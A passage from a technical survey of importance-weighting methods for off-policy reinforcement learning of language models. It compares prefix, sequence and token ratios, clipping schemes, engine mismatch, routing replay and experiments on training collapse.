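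The resulting bias can reverse the direction of learning. In the earlier example of proofs by contradiction, suppose the older model succeeded in 20% of them, the current model succeeds in 80%, and both succeed in 50% of their other proofs. The prefix ratio gives the opening words of a proof by contradiction the same weight whether the old proof went on to succeed or fail. Those words therefore have an average reward of 0.2, and training discourages them. The sequence ratio weights the successes by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the failures by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. This gives the correct average reward of 0.8, and training encourages those words.

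Mao and colleagues make a similar argument against token ratios, using two responses that begin identically but end differently. The argument applies equally to the prefix ratio, which is also the same for both beginnings and equals the token ratio at the first token. Later tokens have less uncorrected text after them, but their weights vary more. In the refusal example, the prefix ratio gives every token of a refusal a weight of 500, so a few responses dominate, as they do with the sequence ratio.

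A separate network that estimates the current model's advantages, as in PPO, could remove the bias if its estimates were accurate. CTPO, like GRPO, does not use one.

Li and colleagues, who developed EPIC, derive another exact formula, which uses the behaviour policy's advantage Aμ:

E over π of R − E over μ of R = Σ over t of E over μ of ρ₁ρ₂ … ρₜ Aμ(yₜ)

The old responses do provide information about the behaviour policy's advantage, so this formula seems to avoid the problem. However, the probability of an early token appears in the prefix ratios of all later tokens, so the exact gradient for that token includes their advantages too. In the example, those later terms would credit the opening words for the current model's better continuation. EPIC leaves these terms out by letting the gradient pass only through the current token's probability.

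### Limiting the prefix ratio

Each of these methods also limits the prefix ratio or replaces it. Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed band from 0.5 to 5 clipped almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones. CTPO's band therefore runs from e^(−0.025√t) to e^(0.05√t), which kept the share of tokens clipped between about 5% and 10% at all positions. The drawback is that late tokens can have very large weights.

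Lei and colleagues consider the raw prefix ratio too unstable for long responses. Their method, MinPRO, multiplies the token's own ratio by the smallest earlier token ratio. This product cannot accumulate over the response, but it approximates the true prefix ratio poorly. After a hundred token ratios of 1.02, the prefix ratio is 7.2 and MinPRO's weight is 1.04. In the refusal example, one later token with a ratio of 1 cancels the effect of the initial 500, so from the third token on, refusals have only twice the weight of other responses instead of a thousand times.

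EPIC starts from a limit on the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over the first t tokens, which may grow by δ per token. For a prefix ratio p, this divergence is exactly the average under the behaviour policy of

p − 1 − log p

because p averages 1. The expression is zero at p = 1 and positive everywhere else. EPIC sets the band for each token by requiring this quantity, multiplied by the geometric mean of the behaviour policy's token probabilities so far, to be at most tδ. The experiments use a δ of 0.0005 below 1 and 0.002 above it. The table compares the resulting bands with CTPO's, assuming a geometric mean of 0.8.

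| Token position | CTPO's band for the prefix ratio | EPIC's band for the prefix ratio | CTPO's largest weight for a good response | EPIC's largest weight for a good response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 to 1.05 | 0.97 to 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.78 to 1.65 | 0.69 to 1.88 | 1.65 | 1.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 4.9 | 0.25 to 5.1 | 4.9 | 1.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 to 148 | 0.0007 to 29 | 148 | 1.0003 |

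The typical prefix ratio falls exponentially with position, and EPIC's much lower limit at 10,000 tokens suits this. CTPO's band allows for the ratios' growing spread but not for this fall.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their band, like PPO's, does not enforce the limit it is based on. They give an example with two possible tokens in which the KL divergence can grow without bound after clipping has removed both gradients.

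The last column of the table is so close to 1 because EPIC weights each token by the t-th root of the prefix ratio, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios so far. Taking the root avoids sudden large gradients in long responses. EPIC still uses the prefix ratio itself to choose which tokens to clip, but beyond the first few hundred tokens, the unclipped tokens have almost equal weights, as they do in GSPO.

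## Training without importance weights, or with less need for them

GSPO and EPIC already weight their unclipped tokens almost equally. Some researchers go further and argue that training does not need importance weights. Others prefer to keep the two policies close together, so that even exact weights would be nearly equal.

### Deriving the update without a sampling assumption

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, give a justification for training without weights. They study REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, with the average reward R̄ of K responses to the same prompt as the baseline. Its update is proportional to

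Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ)

The usual justification requires that the current model wrote the responses. Yao and colleagues start instead from the goal of raising the reward without moving far from the current model, π₀:

maximise E over π of R − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is proportional to π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β). Taking logarithms shows that, under this policy, the quantity

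a(y) = R(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

is the same for every response to the prompt. One can therefore train towards the best policy by reducing the squared differences (aᵢ − aⱼ)² over all pairs of the K responses. Before the first step, π equals π₀, so the log-ratios are zero and each aᵢ is simply Rᵢ. The gradient of one squared difference is then

−2β (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) (∇ log π(yᵢ) − ∇ log π(yⱼ))

Summed over all pairs, the gradient is −2βK Σ (Rᵢ − R̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ), so a gradient descent step is the REINFORCE update. The derivation assumes nothing about the behaviour policy, because a(y) should be equal for all responses, whichever model wrote them.

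Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee improvement. If training eliminated the squared differences for all possible responses, it would reach the same policy regardless of the data's source. A single step still depends on the source, because responses that occur more often in the data contribute more to it. Their example has three possible answers. The last column of the table adds the exactly weighted update for a current policy that picks each answer equally often.

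| Answer | Reward | Behaviour policy's probability | Unweighted update | Exactly weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | −0.174 | −0.200 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.132 | 0.067 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.133 |

The unweighted update favours B because the behaviour policy rarely chose C. It also does not change as the model learns, so repeating it on the same data drives the probability of B towards 1.

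Yao and colleagues conclude that training on old data requires limiting how far the policy moves, choosing the data deliberately, or both. They argue that clipping provides this limit in GRPO and matters much more than the importance weights, which they removed with little effect in their runs. Le Roux and colleagues likewise found that REINFORCE with neither weights nor a limit gets much worse as the data become staler. But clipping uses the token ratio to decide which tokens contribute, so developers still need the behaviour policy's probabilities.

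Other methods limit the model's movement differently. One used for the Kimi models adds a penalty on the squared log-ratio. Another, from Meta, lowers the baseline by a constant. Yao and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a term that makes the model imitate the old responses.

### Regression towards an improved behaviour policy

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, object both to weights, which add variance, and to modifying the generating software to match the training software, which slows generation and does not remove staleness. Their method, OAPL, penalises distance from the behaviour policy μ instead of from the current model. The best policy π* then satisfies

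β log(π*(y) / μ(y)) = R(y) − V, where V = β log(E over μ of e^(R/β))

V is an average over the behaviour policy, so OAPL can estimate it from a group of old responses. It then minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, with π* replaced by the current policy. The update multiplies each response's gradient by R − V − β log w. A sequence ratio of 148 lowers this coefficient by 5β, whereas an importance weight would multiply the gradient by 148. Ritter and colleagues updated the generator's parameters only every 50 or 100 training steps in mathematics and about every 400 in programming.

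The drawback is that OAPL trains the policy towards a modified version of the behaviour policy μ instead of optimising the current policy's expected reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 1, for example, the target makes no response more than 2.7 times as likely as it was under μ, however good the response is. The policy can improve beyond this target only after the generator receives new parameters.

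Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, show that the actual target also depends on the baseline. If A is the advantage, the target's ratio to the behaviour policy satisfies

log w + κw = A / β

where κ is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. With κ = 0, this is the target that Ritter and colleagues intended, and an advantage of 5β gives a ratio of 148. With κ = 1, the ratio is only 3.7. A negative κ makes the target more extreme than intended and very sensitive to errors in the advantage.

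As in TOPR, changing the baseline therefore affects not only the variance but also κ, and with it the policy that training aims at. Estimating V from a small group makes κ negative. OAPL avoids this in practice by using a larger β for the advantage than for the penalty. Sakhi and colleagues instead define the advantage as the reward minus the group average plus β, which guarantees that κ is at least 1. In their tests, with responses 32 to 256 updates old, this version stayed stable, while OAPL became unstable when the penalty was weak or the responses were very stale. On their account, unweighted methods work because they train toward cautious targets, and whether the targets are cautious depends on implementation details.

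### More precise arithmetic

If the two policies are close enough, the choice of weights hardly matters. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces engine mismatch to BF16, the 16-bit number format that most developers use. The smallest representable number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.00098 in FP16, an older 16-bit format, so rounding in FP16 is eight times finer.

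FP16 covers a much narrower range than BF16, and very small gradients can round to zero. The standard solution is to multiply the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same factor before the update. BF16 became popular because it makes this unnecessary. Qi and colleagues argue that BF16's wide range matters less in reinforcement learning, because initial training has already settled the typical size of the model's internal values.

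Under the lognormal approximation, if finer rounding reduced σ eightfold, from 0.05 to about 0.006, the effective sample size for 10,000-token responses would rise from practically zero to 68% of the sample.

Greater precision also addresses a problem that weights cannot correct. Weights direct training towards the policy that works best when the training software computes it, but users receive text from the generating software. If the two programs agree, this problem disappears. Staleness remains, because finer rounding does not make an old model more like a new one. Zhang and colleagues report that changing the precision did not prevent collapse in their test.

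### Replaying the choice of experts

For mixture-of-experts models, Ma and colleagues developed routing replay, which records which experts processed each token during generation and makes the training software use the same ones. The training software still uses its own router's scores to weight each expert's contribution, so the router continues to learn. *Miles v0.1* describes storing the choices as 32-bit integers, which takes about 15 megabytes for a 10,000-token response if the model has 48 layers and uses 8 experts per token. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for stable reinforcement learning.

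Replay removes differences in the choice of experts. It leaves rounding differences in the rest of the computation and differences between old and new parameters, and it has no effect on models without experts.

Replaying old expert choices can also change the target policy. Suppose an older model sent a token to experts 2 and 7, while the current router would choose 2 and 5. With replay, expert 7 learns from this token and expert 5 does not. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this biases the gradient compared with training under the model's own routing, and *PR2* (2026) raises a similar concern about experts that become active after later updates. The training software computes probabilities for a hybrid of new parameters and old expert choices, which nobody will use to generate text. The token ratios can therefore be close to 1 even if the current model,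 using its own routing, gives quite different probabilities.

This objection is weak for fresh responses, because the recorded choices come from the same parameters and the generating software would use them in deployment too. It gets stronger as the responses become more stale.

Jin and colleagues propose dropping responses instead. For each layer, they compare how a response's tokens were distributed among the experts during generation and training. They average the differences over layers and, among responses of similar length, drop the 8% with the largest averages. Combined with capped token ratios, this gave a peak accuracy 4.5 points higher than replay in asynchronous training on mathematics. The measure doesn't detect when two tokens swap experts, because the distribution stays the same. The responses that remain can still differ in routing, token probabilities and staleness.

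### Fresher responses

Conventional systems wait for the longest response in a batch to finish, so they need large batches to keep the hardware busy. PipelineRL, a system by Piché and colleagues, avoids this wait by loading new parameters while responses are still being generated. Its stalest tokens were older than those in the conventional runs, but its effective sample size was similar to that of a conventional system making eight updates per batch.

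PipelineRL saves time by keeping the intermediate results that older parameters computed for the earlier text. In a test with 2,048-token responses and a maximum lag of 32 updates, recomputing these results brought the text only slightly closer to the newest model's distribution. Engine mismatch remains, and early tokens are still stale. Their staleness doubles if the number of processors doubles. Piché and colleagues therefore still use importance weights, capped at 5.

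Responses also become stale while they wait for the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits the average staleness of a response's tokens into a part from generation and a part from waiting. Suppose version 10 of a model writes the first half of a response, version 12 writes the second half, and the trainer uses it at version 17. The tokens are then 6 versions stale on average, with 1 from generation and 5 from waiting.

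PACE discards responses when too many are waiting to be used for training. If 150 are waiting and the target is 100, it aims to reject a third, though it smooths this share over time. Rejecting only the stalest responses would remove many long answers to hard problems. PACE therefore fully counts the staleness a response gains while waiting, but discounts the staleness it gains during generation if a newer model gives the earlier text similar probabilities. In training on math problems, PACE matched the performance of synchronous training, which waits for each batch to finish, while using 47% less processor time.

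PACE does not change the training objective, so the responses it keeps may still need importance weights to correct for remaining staleness and engine mismatch. PACE may also make the data less representative, because it tends to reject the responses on which the model has changed most.

### A lower learning rate once responses get longer

Zhang and colleagues use response length to decide when to reduce the learning rate. In training runs with two models, the average length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. They multiply the step number of this surge by 1.8 and halve the learning rate each time that many steps pass, until it reaches 10% of its initial value. A surge at step 100 would mean halving it every 180 steps.

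Their upper bound on the gradient error from engine mismatch grows with the square of the response length, as Li and Liu's bound for token weights does. They chose the factor of 1.8 from experience rather than deriving it from the theorem. The constant part of the numerical gap remains, as it does with VCPO's smaller steps.

### A rejection test for tokens

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, try to identify old tokens that can count as samples from the current model. Their method, Selective Importance Sampling (SIS), is based on rejection sampling. At each position, let M be the largest token ratio in the vocabulary. The test accepts the token that the old model wrote with probability

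ρₜ / M

Accepted tokens follow the current model's distribution exactly, given the preceding text. Suppose the old model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the current model gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The ratios are 1.4 and 0.6, so M is 1.4. The test always accepts the first token and accepts the second 43% of the time. The first token then makes up 70% of the accepted tokens, which matches its probability under the current model.

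SIS gives accepted tokens a weight of 1, but it also keeps the rejected ones, with their usual ratios. Li and colleagues state that this leaves the gradient estimate unchanged, which is incorrect. A token's average weight becomes

ρₜ + ρₜ(1 − ρₜ) / M

In the example, the average weight is 1 instead of 1.4 for the first token and 0.77 instead of 0.6 for the second. SIS therefore moves the average weights towards 1, most strongly for the token that the old data underrepresent most. Using only the accepted tokens would avoid this error.

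Li and colleagues also argue that SIS reduces the error of token-level training because it lowers the sum of the weights' absolute logarithms. But giving every token a weight of 1 would lower that sum to zero without correcting anything.

To save computation, SIS searches for M only among the old model's most likely tokens, usually the top ten, and leaves the ratios of all other tokens unchanged. The procedure adds about 1% to training time. In tests with a mixture-of-experts model, combining SIS with routing replay made training more stable than either method alone. Even if the test at each token were correct, it would not account for the old model having written the preceding text.

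### Why this does not help with fixed logs

Developers training a model can generate text from a more recent version of it, change how they calculate the update, discard responses or make smaller updates. They can also tolerate some bias in the update because they can test the resulting model on new responses.

Someone evaluating a model from fixed logs has none of these options. The logged responses and the target policy are both fixed, so the evaluator cannot bring the two policies closer together. More accurate arithmetic may correct faulty ratios, but it does not reduce the real difference between the models. Without weights, the average score describes the behaviour policy, not the target policy.

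Rejection sampling would be valid for logs if it accepted or rejected whole responses, but it would discard almost all of them. For a response of 100 tokens from the two-token example, the largest sequence ratio is 1.4¹⁰⁰, so rejection sampling would accept about one response in 400 trillion.

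## What training experiments show about bias, variance and collapse

Researchers can test a training method by training a model with it and measuring how well the model does. Many such runs collapse, meaning that the reward rises for a few hundred updates and then falls, sometimes to zero. Researchers disagree about why this happens and whether importance weights prevent collapse, contribute to it or make no difference.

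### Effective sample size before a collapse

Huang and colleagues make the most direct case that uneven weights cause collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Responses were up to 2,048 tokens long and up to ten updates old. They weighted each response by its sequence ratio, capped at 8, the setting that had delayed collapse longest among the caps and masks they tried. The effective sample size (ESS) declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the generating policy and the current one rose steeply, and accuracy on 500 held-out problems dropped sharply. A smaller model showed the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

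The ESS gave a useful warning here, but the order of events is weak evidence about the cause. The ESS and the KL divergence both measure how far apart the two policies are, only on different scales. In the lognormal approximation, the KL divergence for a whole response is s²/2 and the ESS is about e^(−s²) of the sample, so

ESS / N ≈ e^(−2 KL)

A KL divergence of 1.5 reduces the ESS to 5%. Over a 1,000-token response, that is 0.0015 per token, which would hardly be visible on a chart scaled to show a later spike. The ESS would therefore appear to fall before the KL divergence rises, even if something else, such as overly large updates, were making the policies diverge.

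Huang and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. Their method, VCPO, lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and uses a baseline chosen to minimise variance. Each change on its own made training more stable and accurate than capping alone, and combining them worked best.

The benefit of the lower learning rate is hard to interpret, because smaller steps would help whatever the cause. When Huang and colleagues fixed the learning rate at a tenth of its usual value, the ESS stayed about as high as with VCPO. So the size of the updates affects the ESS, and a low ESS may be a symptom of updates that are too large.

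The baseline experiment is more informative because it doesn't change the learning rate. Huang and colleagues compared their baseline with an earlier one, which was derived for fresh responses and estimates the size of each gradient from the model's output probabilities. Training collapsed with the earlier baseline and remained stable with theirs. This suggests that noise from heavily weighted responses contributes to collapse. But when one response dominates a batch, their baseline nearly cancels its contribution, which also makes the update smaller. A useful control would be to apply the learning rates from a VCPO run in shuffled order. If training were just as stable, the benefit would come from smaller steps in general, not from adjusting them to the ESS.

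With both changes, training remained stable on responses up to 128 updates old and matched the accuracy of synchronous training, which uses fresh responses. Staleness therefore does not have to cause collapse, although allowing responses more than about ten updates old added little further speed.

Huang and colleagues also trained the 7B model to solve problems with up to five tool calls and 12,288 tokens per response. VCPO, with responses up to two updates old, matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105, because each step was about 1.8 times faster and it needed 220 steps instead of 300. The final scores on AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics exam, were 27.8% and 26.7%, a difference of a third of a problem. Training collapsed when it used capped weights without VCPO's other changes.

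In the tool-use task, fresh responses had an ESS of only 55% of the batch, compared with about 100% on MATH. Much of the unevenness in the weights was therefore present before any response became stale.

### Collapse without importance weights

Training can also collapse when no importance weights are used. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, a text-generation program that assigns each token exactly the same probability as the training software does. The researchers compared it with vLLM, a widely used generation program. Their runs used the plain policy gradient and made one update per batch, so neither staleness nor uneven weights could affect them.

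Engine mismatch can destabilise training by itself. With vLLM, the training reward of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the score reached 0.534. A smaller model without experts was also much more stable with VeXact.

The researchers then trained the smaller model with GRPO, making four updates per batch. The reward stayed at about 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, when the training software recomputed the old probabilities for the token ratios, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered and then dropped almost to zero. When vLLM supplied those probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero. VeXact also did better in runs with two other random seeds and with a Llama model.

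In the run with recomputed probabilities, the estimated KL divergence barely changed for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. The importance ratios in that run compared two versions of the model in the training software, so they left out engine mismatch. An ESS computed from them would probably not have shown the problem either. To detect this kind of failure, developers need the probabilities that the generating software used.

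However, those probabilities did not prevent the decline. The researchers think the update improves the policy as the training software computes it, but may not improve the policy as the generating software computes it. In the first ten steps of training on GSM8K, they found that 17.3% of tokens had probabilities that moved against the direction of their advantage with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

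Zhang and colleagues, who proposed lowering the learning rate once responses get longer, argue that the mismatch depends on how training proceeds. In their run with a four-billion-parameter model, the mismatch surged and accuracy collapsed at about the same time, around step 300. The gradients were also growing, although one would expect them to shrink as the model fits its data. The researchers attribute this growth to noise. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch low, whereas a constant rounding error would not change with the learning rate. Li, Zhou and Lan found a roughly constant numerical gap, but their runs were short and may have ended before the gap began to grow.

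The researchers also tested whether training the model on the same problems too often caused the collapse. With only a quarter of the problems, training collapsed slightly later than with all of them, so repetition is an unlikely cause. Their learning-rate schedule kept both this model and an eight-billion-parameter one stable.

Smaller steps prevented collapse in both Huang's and Zhang's experiments. This would be expected whether the cause is noise or bias, because smaller steps reduce the damage from a noisy gradient and also slow the buildup of errors that always point the same way.

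Huang and colleagues' comparisons on GSM8K also cannot separate the effects of staleness from those of numerical differences. The team deliberately used older GPUs on which earlier work found that numerical differences can make training collapse even with fresh responses. Switching to the more precise FP16 format delayed collapse on these GPUs but did not prevent it. Repeating the runs with a program like VeXact would show how much instability remains when staleness is the only source of uneven weights.

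### Whether the weights make a difference

Yao and colleagues, who argue that clipping matters much more than weighting, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, using GSPO with and without its importance weights. They used about 54,000 mathematics problems and updated the generator's parameters every eight steps, so the responses were between zero and seven updates old. The two learning curves mostly overlapped. The researchers concluded that the weights are probably not essential to GSPO, but they call the result preliminary.

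Seven updates is a modest amount of staleness, but older responses might well have given the same result, because GSPO's length-averaged ratios stay so close to 1. The experiment therefore shows that GSPO can do without its own importance weights, but leaves open what would happen with weights that differ substantially between responses.

Any advantage of GSPO over GRPO must therefore come mainly from how it clips. The experiments with VESPO and CTPO, described below, include ten comparisons between GSPO and GRPO, run by researchers who had developed neither method. GSPO had the higher average accuracy in six of them. The differences ranged from 7.2 percentage points in its favour to 2.4 against it.

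Yao and colleagues also removed the token weights from a version of GRPO. In training on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this made almost no difference, even when responses were 8 to 23 updates old. But the clipping band ran from 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping had already removed many of the tokens whose weights would have mattered most. Removing the clipping as well led to collapse. Unweighted training with a band from 0.4 to 3 was faster and remained stable, except when all the data came from the initial model. Comparing weighted and unweighted training with this wider band would better test whether the weights matter, because they could vary much more.

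Zheng and colleagues, of the Qwen team, reached the opposite conclusion about token weights. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on responses of up to 32,768 tokens. They generated text in an 8-bit number format and trained in a 16-bit one to make the engine mismatch large. With fresh responses and one update per batch, training was most stable with token weights. Without them, training soon collapsed and the model's output became much less varied. Replaying the generator's choice of experts did not prevent this.

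These results are compatible because the weights corrected different problems. Yao and colleagues set engine mismatch aside and studied staleness, which clipping also limits. Zheng and colleagues used weights to correct engine mismatch. Their clipping rule could not detect this mismatch because it compared two policies that both ran in the training software.

A small example suggests why ratios this close to 1 can matter. Suppose the generating software gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.50, while the training software gives them 0.52 and 0.48. The advantage is the same whichever token comes next, so there is nothing to learn from the choice. The model computes these probabilities from a raw score, or logit, for each token. The gradient of log π with respect to the first token's logit is 0.48 if the first token appears and −0.52 if the second does.

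| | First token | Second token | Average over generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient without weights | 0.48 | −0.52 | −0.02 |
| Token ratio | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Gradient with weights | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

Without importance weights, training pushes the logit even though the choice of token makes no difference. A positive advantage pushes it towards the generating software's probabilities, and a negative one pushes it away from them. The generating and training software use the same parameters, so an update need not close the gap between their probabilities, and the next update may push in the same direction again. This push can therefore accumulate over many updates, whereas noise tends to cancel.

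Other experiments support correcting engine mismatch. In the VeXact study, the best correction combined capped token weights with a rule that dropped responses whose total mismatch was too large. Training with vLLM and this correction produced results close to those with VeXact. In their learning-rate study, Zhang and colleagues found that, of the weighting methods they tried, only capped token weights prevented collapse. Most of the others delayed collapse, but the model then did worse than without a correction.

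Token weights alone did not keep training stable once Zheng and colleagues made several updates per batch. With two or four updates, training collapsed early if they left out either clipping or routing replay. They also compared two kinds of replay. One fixes the experts that the training software selected with the old parameters, so it does not change the target policy in the first update. The other fixes the experts that the generating software selected, which also reduces engine mismatch but changes the target from the start. Replaying the training software's selections worked better with two updates per batch, and replaying the generating software's worked better with four or eight. The researchers suggest that the harm from changing the target outweighs the benefit when responses are nearly fresh, but that the benefit outweighs the harm as responses become staler.

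### Comparisons between ratios

The main comparisons differ on which ratio is best. In each row of the table, the preferred ratio is the one used in the researchers' own method.

| Study | Model size | Longest response (tokens) | Staleness | Preferred ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 30B, with experts | 32,768 | 1 to 8 updates per batch | Token ratio, capped at 5 | Similar peaks in all stable runs |
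| Shen and colleagues (VESPO) | 30B, with experts | 16,384 | 8 updates per batch | Sequence ratio, reshaped | VESPO 70.0%, GSPO 59.1%, GRPO 57.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues (CTPO) | 4B | 8,000 | Not reported | Prefix ratio | CTPO 51.4%, GSPO 47.7%, GRPO 43.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues (CTPO) | 14B | 8,000 | Not reported | Prefix ratio | CTPO 58.8%, GSPO 55.5%, GRPO 54.6% |
| Huang and colleagues (VCPO) | 7B | 2,048 | Up to 10 updates | Sequence ratio, capped at 8 | VCPO 71.6%, fresh responses 72.0% |

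The accuracies are not comparable between rows, because the models and test problems differ.

Shen and colleagues report the largest advantage. They compared VESPO with three other methods at five levels of staleness, and the next table gives their results for the 30-billion-parameter model. SAPO replaces clipping with a smooth function of the token ratio.

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
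|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0% | 59.9% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 59.1% | 51.7% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 51.1% | 58.3% | 50.5% | 67.3% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 50.0% | 20.9% | 64.5% |
| 64 | 48.6% | 47.6% | 16.5% | 61.8% |

VESPO's lead is too large and consistent to be due to chance alone, but it was much smaller with other models. VESPO tied with SAPO at 60.9% on an eight-billion-parameter model without experts, and led GRPO by 28.3% to 26.8% on a three-billion-parameter one. Shen and colleagues also trained the 30-billion-parameter model to write code without changing VESPO's constants, and VESPO averaged 63.0% to SAPO's 61.8%.

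GRPO scored three points higher with eight updates per batch than with four, which suggests that differences of a few points may be noise. For each method, Shen and colleagues also report the checkpoint with the highest average on the test problems. This raises all the scores and hides later collapses, such as GSPO's around step 1,200 in the run with four updates per batch.

The rival methods may also have been at a disadvantage, because Shen and colleagues ran them with published settings but chose VESPO's constants by experiment. They ran TOPR with a length-averaged ratio, which stays close to 1 and so barely reduces the weight of bad responses that have become unlikely. Its score of 48.7% is therefore weak evidence of how TOPR would perform with the sequence ratio.

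In one of their ablations, training collapsed around step 350 when they normalised VESPO by response length, which appears to show that averaging over length is harmful. They blame a bias towards long responses, but there is a simpler explanation if the normalisation applies to the log-ratio, as in GSPO. It would bring most ratios close to 1, where VESPO gives a weight of about 1. VESPO also has no clipping, so the normalised version would be almost the same as unweighted REINFORCE without clipping, which also collapsed in Yao and colleagues' experiments.

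The evidence for the prefix ratio is weaker. Zhang and colleagues, who developed CTPO, trained models to solve mathematics problems with the help of Python code. On the 14-billion-parameter model, CTPO beat GSPO by 3.3 points on average. Most of that gain depended on CTPO's clipping band, which widens with token position. With a fixed band, CTPO averaged 55.7%, only 0.2 points above GSPO. About three quarters of the difference between the two versions of CTPO came from AIME 2025, where the widening band raised the score from 55.5% to 65.0%, or by about three problems out of 30.

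Methods often perform worse when other researchers test them. M2PO's developers reported stable training on responses at least 256 updates old, but Huang and colleagues found that it became unstable with responses 12 updates old and sometimes masked nearly every token. They suggest that their mixture of fresh and stale responses may be the cause, and numerical differences on their hardware may have contributed. CISPO collapsed around step 280 in Shen and colleagues' test, although MiniMax had used it to train several models.

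Experiments disagree even on whether to cap sequence ratios or token ratios. The sequence cap delayed collapse longest in Huang and colleagues' tests, but only the token cap prevented it in Zhang and colleagues' learning-rate study. Response length may explain the difference, since sequence ratios should do worse as responses get longer. Huang and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens in those tests, while the average length in the other study rose to between 3,000 and 4,000. However, the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

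A study's length limit is also a poor guide to the response lengths it tested. Shen and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens, yet they describe GSPO's rise above 3,000 tokens as a spike. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how VESPO would perform on responses of 10,000 tokens, where its weights would be far more uneven.

Nearly all these experiments use mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Few report more than one or two random seeds for each comparison. The methods are also compared by final accuracy, which depends on clipping, the learning rate and the choice of checkpoint as well as on the importance weights. A method with a less accurate gradient can still score higher if its errors make the updates more conservative.

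### Measuring the gradient error directly

A more decisive experiment would compare each method's gradient with the true one. Researchers could save two versions of a model, some updates apart, and generate a very large set of fresh responses with the newer version. Averaging the plain policy gradient over those responses would give a reference gradient. Researchers could then draw many batches of responses from the older version, compute the gradient with each kind of weight, and compare the results with the reference. Generating all the text with VeXact would isolate the effect of staleness. Repeating the experiment with ordinary software would add the effect of engine mismatch.

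The spread between batches would give the variance. Measuring the bias takes more care, because the reference gradient is noisy too. Simply squaring the difference between the two averages would count this noise as bias. The researchers could instead split both sets of responses into independent halves, A and B, and multiply the differences:

squared bias ≈ (ĝ_A − g_A) · (ĝ_B − g_B)

Here ĝ is the average gradient from old responses. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out in the product, leaving the squared length of the bias. Large models have billions of parameters, but the researchers could compare the gradients on a random subset of them.

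The experiment should vary response length and staleness separately, for example from 500 to 30,000 tokens and from one update to 64. If the usual argument is right, the sequence ratio would have little bias but rapidly growing variance, and the token ratio would have the reverse. The results would show the length at which one ratio becomes more accurate than the other, and how much bias capping or reshaping the weights adds while reducing variance.

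The researchers could also make a single update with each estimate, using steps of equal size, and measure the change in reward on new responses. This would show whether a more accurate gradient increases reward more. An estimate that is slightly too small but points in the right direction would do well on this test even though it scores badly on bias.

Both measurements should include rewards from a model trained on human preferences, which the experiments above barely cover. Such a model can give high scores to answers that people would not prefer. As training makes those answers more likely, their importance weights rise, so the few responses that dominate a batch could be the ones on which the reward model is least reliable. An accurate gradient would then raise the reward model's scores without improving the answers. The researchers would need new human comparisons to detect this.

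## Reweighting old preference data

Developers often collect human preferences once, on an early model's responses, and keep using them as the model changes. As training continues, the reward model scores responses less and less like the ones people compared. Its scores may keep rising after people stop finding the responses any better, a problem researchers call overoptimisation. One proposed remedy is to reweight the old comparisons.

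### The weight of a comparison

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which says that a person prefers response a to response b with probability 1 / (1 + e^(R(b) − R(a))), where R is the reward. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the training loss for the pair is

log(1 + e^(R(y⁻) − R(y⁺)))

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, aim for a low average loss on pairs that the current policy would write. A person's choice between two given responses does not depend on which model wrote them, so the probability of that choice cancels from the weight. What remains is a product of two sequence ratios:

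w = [π(y⁺) / μ(y⁺)] × [π(y⁻) / μ(y⁻)]

In the lognormal approximation, the logarithm of each ratio has variance s². If the two ratios are independent, the logarithm of their product has variance 2s², so the effective sample size as a fraction of the sample is the square of what it would be for one ratio.

| σ per token | Tokens per response | ESS / N, one response | ESS / N, pair |
|---|---|---|---|
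| 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
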